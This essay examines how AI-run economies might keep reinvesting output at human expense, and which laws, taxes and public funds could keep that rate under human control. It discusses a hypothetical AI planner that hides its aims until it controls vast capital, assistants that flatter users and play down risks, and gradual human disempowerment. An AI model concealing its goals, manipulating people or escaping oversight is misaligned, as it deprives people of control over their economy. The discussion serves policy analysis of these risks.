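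One reply is that people who don't work already do well in many countries. Pensioners produce little for the market, but they vote, own property and have children who care about them. The effort constraint was also a poor safeguard, since it didn't stop the famines of 1932–33 or 1959–61. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments respect votes and property partly because they still need people's cooperation. Nobody can test that claim yet, because no government has ever been able to do without its people's work. Even dictators have needed human soldiers and police, who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

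### Two planners who look the same

Suppose one planner intends to build machines for years and then serve people, while another will never serve them. The two might make the same investments for a long time. This is an inference from the two-sector model and the turnpike theorem, and no study seems to have tested it with AI systems.

Suppose people in the economy of 100 workshops think the two kinds of planner are equally likely. If both kinds would build only workshops for the first nine years, watching the planner during that time leaves the odds at 50:50. When its choice in the tenth year shows which kind it is, the planner already controls 51,200 workshops, 512 times as many as at the start.

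Asking for an early share of houses might not reveal which planner means to build them either. One extra house in the third year means one fewer workshop, and that workshop would have multiplied into 64 by the tenth year. So a planner that means to build houses could truthfully say that each house built now means 64 fewer later. The other planner could give the same reason, with equally correct arithmetic.

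A planner that supplies houses along the way gives better evidence of its aims, but how much better depends on how many it supplies. If 1% of the workshops make houses each year, the economy has only 4% fewer workshops at the start of the tenth year than if none did. A planner with other aims could easily accept that loss to keep people's trust. If 20% make houses, the economy has 61% fewer workshops. A planner with other aims would be much less willing to give up that many, though a very patient one might still do so if people could otherwise replace it.

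People may be able to inspect an AI planner's internal workings, which nobody could do with Stalin. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced Qwen3-4B's preference for short-term or long-term options to particular layers of the model. They could read the preference from one layer with 99% accuracy, and they more than tripled the odds that the model favoured the long-term option by altering its internal activity. But reading this preference wouldn't distinguish the two planners, because both prefer the long term. An inspector would need to know what each planner would eventually do with the workshops, which is much harder to find out.

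Even an honest planner may fail to switch from making machines to making consumer goods, as Brezhnev's government failed to do in the early 1970s. An AI planner with more control over its factories might do better, but by the time it tried to switch, it might also have thousands of plants that can only make machines.

### Steel for robots, robots for steel

These examples involve a single planner, but a market of AI-run firms might drift from human welfare without one. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers to support their families, its chief executive to buy a yacht, and its customers to drive their children to football practice. Then the company replaces the inventor, workers and executive with machines, and an automated investment fund buys the shares.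 Finally, the company stops selling to people, and its batteries power trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms.

In Alexander's simplest case, one company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They sell to each other and expand together, though no one else wants steel or robots. The steel-and-machine economy shows that such a loop can be physically possible, but it is harder to explain why anyone would set one up.

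Alexander doubts that anyone would deliberately create a closed loop of companies that serves no human demand, and thinks one would have to form by accident. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on. Every company should therefore serve some human demand in the end. People also own the first companies, and through them all the others.

The choice could drift by accident if each company in a long chain slightly misjudges what its customers want. If every link preserved 99% of the original purpose, only 37% would be left after 100 links. These figures are invented, but Alexander gives a real example of automated decisions going wrong, in which two pricing programs raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. People noticed quickly because the price was absurd, but a slightly excessive order for steel would be much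 harder to spot.

Alexander also considers people who deliberately create organisations with aims of their own, such as an automated charity that funds mathematics. He expects these to remain minor if they start with, say, 0.1% of the economy's wealth. But they could become important if they reinvest more of their income than other owners do. If capital earns 50% a year, the charity reinvests everything and everyone else reinvests 40% of their income, a charity that starts with 0.1% of all capital will own half of it after 31 years.

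The economist Robert Murphy replied within weeks in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), pointing out that the two companies need iron ore, and somebody owns the mines. If people own them, robots can't multiply without human approval. He thinks property rights in space would let people stop robots from filling the solar system. He compares the problem to cattle overgrazing public land, which happens because nobody owns the grass.

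Murphy is right that the loop's ore isn't free, and owners who acted together could control the loop's growth. The steel-and-machine economy uses 80% of its output to reproduce itself. If mine owners charged a tenth of all output for their ore, growth would drop from 25% to 12.5%. If they charged a fifth, it would stop. But if many people owned mines, some would probably sell for less. They would have no reason to care what the steel was for, and owning ore wouldn't give any one of them a reason to stop the loop.

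Murphy also argued that machines would only control resources they had earned by providing goods and services to their human owners. A commenter on the post asked why efficient robots couldn't then earn enough to buy the land and the mines. Murphy replied that enslaved people in America in 1855 could have built a separate economy only if their owners had freed them, and that an owner who frees a robot has likewise made a choice. But even if every such choice was deliberate and every sale was fair, families could sell one mine at a time until people owned very little. Another commenter noted that a claim to an asteroid is weak if only robots have been there.

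### Losing influence or losing dinner

Kulveit and colleagues think that companies, governments and culture could drift away from human interests together, even if no AI system tried to seize power. People influence the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and votes, and also without trying, because they do most of the work and most of the buying. Wages have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. If that income disappears, people lose much of their power as consumers unless they receive money in some other way. Firms that kept people in charge of investment might also lose to faster rivals that didn't.

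The study distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose output grows from 100 units to 10,000 while human consumption grows from 75 to 500. People consume almost seven times as much, but their share of output falls from 75% to 5%. This is a relative loss, since people live better than before but have little say over how the other 95% is used.

An absolute loss means that people can't get what they need. Suppose people's incomes double, but AI-run firms bid so hard for land and energy that the price of food and heating triples. People can now buy a third less of both, even though GDP is rising quickly. Some goods might vanish because too few buyers are left to keep the factories running. Other things, such as entertainment, could stay cheap, so an average price index might hide the shortage.

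A reinvestment rate of 95% is compatible with widespread comfort in a huge economy and with hunger in a smaller one. To know which has happened, someone has to measure what people consume and how it is shared.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the study, objects that humanity could lose its wages without losing its income. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, the ease of copying them might push those wages down to the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would still direct demand. If most of them owned very little, the danger would be that a few people held all the power.

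The notes also express doubt that competition would force owners to give up their property. An owner can let an AI system invest without supervision and still own the proceeds. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to cooperate if they saw themselves losing control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. The author guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is a tenth as likely as a human power grab or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

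This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose. It is less reassuring about the reinvestment rate, because an owner who lets an AI system manage everything may also let it decide how much to pay out. An adviser with the extreme patience that *AI Financial Advice* describes would keep recommending another year of growth, so the owner might spend hardly any of the money despite having a legal right to all of it.

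The notes describe a similar route, in which many companies sell AI systems that don't seek power but do pursue some worthless projects of their own. People come to regard this as harmless, and prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. A few sensible investors keep control of their money, but they own a shrinking share of the economy. The author finds this scenario more convincing than expected, though still less worrying than the other dangers.

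Another disagreement is over whether people could wait to address the problem. The notes suggest they could, since a gradual problem would become easier to understand as it developed and AI could help solve it. That may be true of a drift over decades. But if people took seven years to recognise a problem in an economy that doubles every 14 months, the economy would by then be 64 times its original size.

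### What if the machines benefit?

Alexander describes his imagined economy as vast, efficient and utterly pointless, which assumes that nobody inside it has a life worth caring about. Some utilitarians disagree and argue that AI systems could have experiences that matter as much as human ones. If they are right, people might lose influence much as Europe's aristocrats did during industrialisation. Many aristocrats still lived well, and the change benefited a far larger number of other people.

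If this is right, the usual accounts misdescribe part of a machine economy. A plantation owner could record food for enslaved workers as a production cost, like fuel, even though those workers were consumers as much as anyone else. National accounts similarly treat the electricity that runs an AI system as an input. If the system can suffer or feel pleasure, some of that electricity may be closer to consumption, in which case a larger share of output serves someone than the accounts show.

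The argument from AI welfare depends on whether AI systems have experiences, and nobody knows how to establish that. A planner could also use it to defend any level of human consumption, however low, by claiming that its machines were happy. Even if that were true, people who went hungry would be no better off. And a steel mill that exists only to supply the next steel mill benefits AI systems no more than it benefits people. So even people who count AI welfare fully would need evidence that the extra machines improve somebody's life.

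## What could keep the rate under human control?

Patient owners, rival governments and AI planners could each push the reinvestment rate above what most people want. As long as machines need human workers, the threat of strikes and slow work holds it down a little. Once machines no longer need workers, people would have to rely on laws, taxes and property.

Three questions help in judging any of these instruments. Does it change the reinvestment rate, or only who receives the income? Can it survive if some owners or countries refuse to adopt it? And who can repeal it?

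### A guaranteed minimum

The simplest way to control the rate is a law that guarantees people a minimum amount of consumption. Its effect depends on how the minimum grows. Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of net output and capital earns 59% a year. The law guarantees people 50 units at first, and the planner reinvests the rest.

| Guarantee | Consumption in year 5 | Share of output | Consumption in year 10 | Share of output |
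|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 50 units | 50 | 5% | 50 | 0.3% |
| Grows by 20% a year | 136 | 20% | 369 | 4% |
| Half of net output | 219 | 50% | 955 | 50% |

The fixed guarantee keeps people fed, but after a few years it hardly affects the reinvestment rate. Even a guarantee that grows by 20% a year soon falls far behind the economy. Only the guarantee set as a share of output holds the rate down permanently.

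The guaranteed share is also the hardest guarantee to keep when competing with a country that reinvests everything. The fixed guarantee takes few enough resources to keep in almost any competition, so a country that expects a long contest might keep it and give up the share.

A guaranteed cash payment could lose value if AI-run firms bid up the price of land and energy. A law that promised specific amounts of food, housing, heating and medical care would be safer, though officials would have to keep the list up to date. An ordinary majority could repeal that law. Putting the guarantee in a constitution would make repeal harder, but courts could enforce it only if the government obeyed them.

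### Norway's rule and Alaska's dividend

Norway puts all the state's net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests abroad. Only parliament can decide to withdraw money, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. Since 2001 a guideline has said that withdrawals should, over time, match the return the fund expects to earn after inflation. The government estimated this return at 4% a year in 2001 and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. If the estimate is right, following the guideline lets the state spend the return while the fund keeps its purchasing power indefinitely.

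The guideline isn't a strict limit. Norway spent more than the guideline in the early 2000s after share prices fell, in the financial crisis of 2009 and in the pandemic of 2020. The framework allows this in bad years if the government spends less in good ones. The ministry estimates in *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026* that spending 2.7% in normal years averages about 3% in the long run, once bad years are included.

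Recent governments have stayed close to that figure. The 2027 budget proposal would use 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) reports that a deal between parties in November added 7.4 billion kroner. That is only about 0.03% of the fund.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global (GPFG) has kept growing because it has earned much more than the government has taken out. In 2025 it returned around 15%, and the state paid in over 300 billion kroner more than it withdrew, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*. The fund now pays for more than a quarter of government spending.

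This success has made the budget depend on share prices. The fund fell from over 20,000 billion kroner in February 2025 to just under 18,000 billion in April. A percentage rule also lets spending rise whenever the fund does. Spending from the fund was 10.2% of Norway's non-oil output in 2024, and *The Revised National Budget* (Norwegian Government) puts it at 12.6% for 2026. The IMF (2025) concludes that the rule has served Norway well but that spending is rising and tends to go up in good times, when the economy least needs it.

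In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the fund's principal but not spend it. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend directly to most residents under a formula set by ordinary law. The formula takes 21% of the fund's total net income over five years and divides half of that among eligible residents.

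The state followed the formula until 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled the next year that the formula wasn't binding, because the legislature has to approve the money each year and the governor can veto it. In 2018 the legislature capped yearly withdrawals at 5.25% of the fund's average value, and later at 5%. But the cap doesn't determine how to divide that money between government services and dividends.

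Alaska paid residents $1,000 each in 2025, when the formula would have given them over $3,500. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought about three times as much as the same amount did in 2025. In 1999, 83% of voters in Alaska opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government, but that vote was only advisory.

In both places the strongest rules protect the capital, and weaker ones govern what people receive. Alaska's principal has survived, while its dividend has shrunk. Giving the capital stronger protection makes sense for a state that might spend its oil money too fast. In a machine economy the bigger risk may be that people receive too little, so a constitution should fix a minimum payout and leave any extra saving to ordinary politics.

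### Living well or keeping influence

Norway's rule ties spending from its oil fund to the fund's expected real return, estimated at 3%. The rule would be ambiguous in an economy where capital earned 50% a year. The fund could keep paying out 3% of its capital, or it could pay out its whole return of 50% and never grow.

The table compares these with a fund that pays out half its return. Each fund starts with 100 units of capital and is small compared with the economy. All other owners reinvest everything, and growth compounds continuously.

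| Yearly payout | Payment at the start | In year 5 | In year 10 | Share of total wealth halves in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of capital | 3 | 31 | 330 | 23 years |
| Half the return | 25 | 87 | 305 | 3 years |
| The whole return | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1.4 years |

(If the funds added their returns only once a year, the first two would take about 34 and 4 years to lose half their share.)

The fund that pays out half its return gives its members a good life. Their payments grow 25% a year and reach 12 times the starting amount after ten years. But by then the fund's share of total wealth has fallen to 8% of its starting level, and its members have little say in what the economy builds. The fund that pays out 3% keeps most of its influence, but its members receive less than the other fund's members until the tenth year.

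A payout rule for everyone would remove this conflict. If all owners had to pay out half their return, the national reinvestment rate would fall to 50% and nobody would lose influence by consuming. Trammell and Patel suggest something similar, a minimum spending rate for individuals like the one that applies to American charitable foundations. They point out that it amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level.

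The spending minimum would have to be a share of the return, because the 5% of assets required of foundations would be far too low. Owners would also try to pass off investment as spending, for example by calling a research laboratory a hobby, so someone would have to check that reported spending was real.

### Taxes after wages disappear

Governments now raise much of their money from wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour could raise as workers' share of income shrinks. If people work 0.5% more when their take-home pay rises by 1%, the tax could raise up to 50% of output when wages are two-thirds of income, 18% when they are a fifth and 5% when they are a twentieth. Taxes of all kinds now raise about 25% of US output.

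As long as people are still the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mostly on taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, because an owner who puts off spending will pay the same rate later. It works like a one-time tax on the wealth people already have, plus a tax on wages if there are any. The government could pay out the revenue equally to everyone.

For the same reason, a consumption tax does little to change the reinvestment rate. It moves consumption from owners to other people, while owners save about as much as before. It also raises very little from the owners who save most. Suppose an owner earns 100 units, reinvests 98 and spends 2. If the tax doubles the price of everything the owner buys, the government gets 1 unit, and even a much higher tax could not raise more than the 2 units the owner spends.

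Korinek and Lockwood sort popular tax proposals by what they tax. A tax on AI services that households buy, such as a subscription or a cleaning robot's visit, is a consumption tax, while a tax on computing hardware or robots is a capital tax. They advise against relying on capital taxes at this stage because such taxes discourage productive investment. That advice is sound if owners are investing about as much as society wants. But if rivalry or a few very patient owners have pushed the rate too high, discouraging investment would be a benefit.

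They imagine a later stage in which an AI system owns all the capital and uses some of the output for its own purposes. Taxes on human wages or spending can't reach this output, so the government has to tax capital itself. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. If the government takes too much now, less is left to grow, and if it always waits, people never get anything.

In their simplest case, where η is 1, the best tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. The government charges it on the capital and the year's output together, not on income alone. They also give a formula for other values of η, and its results are very different when returns are high. This table uses a discount rate of about 4%, and the return is what remains after the AI system's own spending:

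| Return on capital | Best tax if η = 1 | Share of the return people get | Best tax if η = 2 | Share of the return people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 84% | 4.4% | 92% |
| 20% | 4% | 24% | 11% | 63% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% | 20% | 60% |

A 4% tax on capital takes most of the return when capital grows slowly, but only an eighth of it when capital earns 50%. A government that wrote 4% into law because it suited today's economy could therefore leave nearly all of the return to the machines. As in the Ramsey formula, people have to decide how much they value a gain to their richer future selves.

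A harvesting tax changes the reinvestment rate more directly than any other tax Korinek and Lockwood consider, because it diverts output from building machines to human consumption. Its political weakness is that the model assumes the government can tax an AI system that owns every machine in the economy, without explaining why the system would pay. Today's corporate taxes are the closest existing equivalent, but companies can deduct interest and the wear on their equipment, which exempts most of the ordinary return on capital. A government that wanted a harvesting tax would need to change those rules while it could still enforce them.

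Taxes on things nobody can make more of avoid some of these problems. An owner can't move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Korinek and Lockwood add radio frequencies, satellite orbits and unique datasets, along with monopoly profits. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income, and a tax on them can't raise more than that. In a huge economy, 5% of output could support everyone comfortably, but the other 95% could still go into machines.

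### A tax that owners can't escape

Trammell and Patel argue that stopping the largest fortunes from growing faster than the rest would require a steeply progressive tax on capital. The tax would have to be much higher than any in force today. In the example of the patient family, a government would have to take 25 units a year for every 100 the family owned to keep the family's share steady. If the return were 5% instead of 50%, it would need to take only 2.5. In 2013, Thomas Piketty used a 2% tax on fortunes above 5 million euros as an illustration.

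Such a tax would also slow growth more than it does now, because growth in a machine economy comes mainly from saving. Trammell and Patel accept the slower growth. They would put much of the tax on big inheritances, which discourages saving less because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will consume themselves. The effect on the reinvestment rate would depend on what happened to the money. If the recipients reinvested it all, ownership would be more equal but the rate wouldn't fall.

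Owners could escape a national tax by building their new machines elsewhere, and at high returns they could do this within a year. Trammell and Patel expect moving to get even easier, because equipment will wear out or become obsolete sooner and robot factories won't need a local workforce. Some factories might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's territory.

Today's tax havens stay small because they have few people, so larger countries can put pressure on them. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. A haven full of robots might not stay small. If it started with 1% of the world's capital and grew by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 25%, it would have half of the world's capital after about 25 years. Other countries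 would need to put pressure on it early, while they were still much larger.

The closest thing to a global capital tax so far is a 2021 agreement among more than 130 governments that large multinationals should pay a tax of at least 15% on their profits. The United States never adopted the rules, and in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt American multinationals from most of them. If governments struggle to cooperate on a 15% tax on profits, they would find it much harder to cooperate on a tax that took half of all returns. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help governments detect cheating and make credible promises, but they call this hope tenuous.

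### Giving people the shares

A government can also own part of the capital or give shares to its citizens. Korinek and Lockwood favour doing this early because it insures people against uncertainty about AI. If AI replaces workers, the shares should rise in value just as wages disappear, and if AI disappoints, the shares earn little but people still have their wages.

Several policies and proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give governments or citizens more ownership of capital. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, and that August the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In October 2025 Anthropic included national funds with stakes in AI among its policy ideas. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Under a law passed in July 2025,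 the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. This costs around $3.6 billion a year, or about 0.002% of what American households own.

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI would have to be for the public's share of AI income to fund a payment to everyone worth 11% of US GDP. If the public receives about 15% of AI income, AI has to be five to seven times as productive as today's automation at the tasks machines can do. If the public receives 33%, about three times is enough. A 100% share would lower the requirement further, but each extra percentage point helps less. The public could collect its share through taxes or through ownership, as Singapore and Abu Dhabi do.

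Nayebi's model assumes that the economy always saves the same share of output, so it can't show whether public ownership would change the reinvestment rate. The direct effect may be small. Suppose a public fund owns a tenth of all capital and pays out half its return, while other owners reinvest 95%. The national rate is then 90.5%, instead of 95% without the fund. Because the fund reinvests less than other owners, its share of capital shrinks and the national rate rises back toward 95%.

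A public fund also can't make companies pay out more unless it controls them. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares and can't hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. It couldn't stop a founder with a voting majority from spending all the profit on data centres. It could sell shares and give people the money, but it would then own less.

Companies' own promises are easier to undo. Under a "windfall clause", an AI company would commit itself to sharing extraordinary profits with the public. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead.

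Shares that people own personally are harder for a government to take back, but people can sell them. Between 1992 and 1994 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for a few dollars, often because they needed the money, and a small group ended up with the most valuable firms. To keep ownership broad, a country would probably have to stop people from selling their shares while letting them spend part of what the shares earned.

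### Checks on whoever plans

Soviet leaders argued about investment in roubles without knowing how much they were building or how people were living. A legislature that wanted to control an AI planner would first need figures that the planner didn't produce. An independent office could visit households and record what they ate, how much space they had and how long they waited for treatment. It would also have to track the physical capital that the investment budget paid for.

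The people who produce such figures need protection. The Soviet census of 1937 counted 162 million people, millions fewer than the leaders had expected, partly because of famine. The government suppressed the results and had the head of the statistical service, Ivan Kraval, shot.

Even in democracies, politicians punish statisticians for unwelcome numbers. Greek prosecutors pursued the statistician Andreas Georgiou for years after he reported that the 2009 budget deficit was larger than previously stated. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. Fixed terms, guaranteed budgets and dismissal only by a court would help protect statisticians, and similar protection could cover engineers and officials who report that a project is failing.

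If it had reliable figures, a legislature could publish a reinvestment rate and vote on it at fixed intervals. The intervals would have to be short, because in an economy that doubles every 14 months, output grows almost 11-fold during a four-year parliament. The legislature could instead vote each time the economy doubled.

What happens when no vote takes place also matters. The US Constitution doesn't allow Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so the money runs out unless Congress renews it. Permission to invest more than replacement requires could expire too. A planner that wanted to keep expanding would then have to persuade people to renew the permission, and people wouldn't have to find a way to stop it, as they would if the permission were permanent.

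A vote on the overall rate wouldn't be enough if most factories could only make machines. So the legislature should also decide what share of new capital goes to industries that serve people, long before people need the goods.

Voters would need more than one forecast of what each rate would bring. Feldman wanted politicians to have several plans to choose from, and the Netherlands does something similar. Since 1986, its economic planning bureau has calculated the effects of parties' manifestos before elections, at the parties' request. But the bureau applies its own methods to every manifesto, so any mistake in those methods affects every result. Rival teams with access to the same data would be safer, especially if each had its own AI systems.

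These checks do little about competition from abroad. People could learn from them that a race was halving their consumption, but they would still need an agreement with the other side to stop it. A government could also repeal nearly all of the checks, as Stalin did in effect when he purged Gosplan.

### The case against political control

Voters might choose to consume too much now, because future generations can't vote and politicians gain from handing out money before an election. The Pacific island of Nauru earned a fortune from phosphate and had spent or lost nearly all of it by the early 2000s. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the election for governor of Alaska after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what residents had missed.

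But voters have also chosen to save. Alaskans approved their fund by about two to one, and Norwegian governments of both left and right have kept to the spending guideline. In a machine economy, voters would also see more clearly what they lose by consuming early. At a 50% return, consuming one unit today means giving up more than seven units in five years, when most of today's voters would still be alive. They would have less reason to save for a distant future in which people were already extremely rich, and as the choice of η shows, saving less for that future isn't necessarily a mistake.

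Governments can also steal from public funds or use them for their own ends. People connected to Malaysia's state investment fund 1MDB diverted about $4.5 billion from it, according to American prosecutors. Even an honest government that owned large AI companies would find it hard to let them fail, so public ownership could bring back the soft budget constraint. The government would also profit from the companies it was supposed to regulate, and a legislature that relied on their growth for revenue might vote for a higher reinvestment rate than its citizens wanted.

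Norway limits these risks by investing its fund abroad and holding small stakes in thousands of companies. A country whose own firms dominated AI might not be able to do the same, and a fund with such small stakes would have little influence over what those firms built.

A government that lives off its capital may also stop needing its citizens. Abu Dhabi collects income through ownership, but its people can't vote their rulers out. Norwegians had an elected parliament for 150 years before they had oil money, and the state still taxes their work. Norway's record shows that an existing democracy can keep a payout rule for a generation, but not that the rule would last if the state no longer needed anyone's work or taxes.
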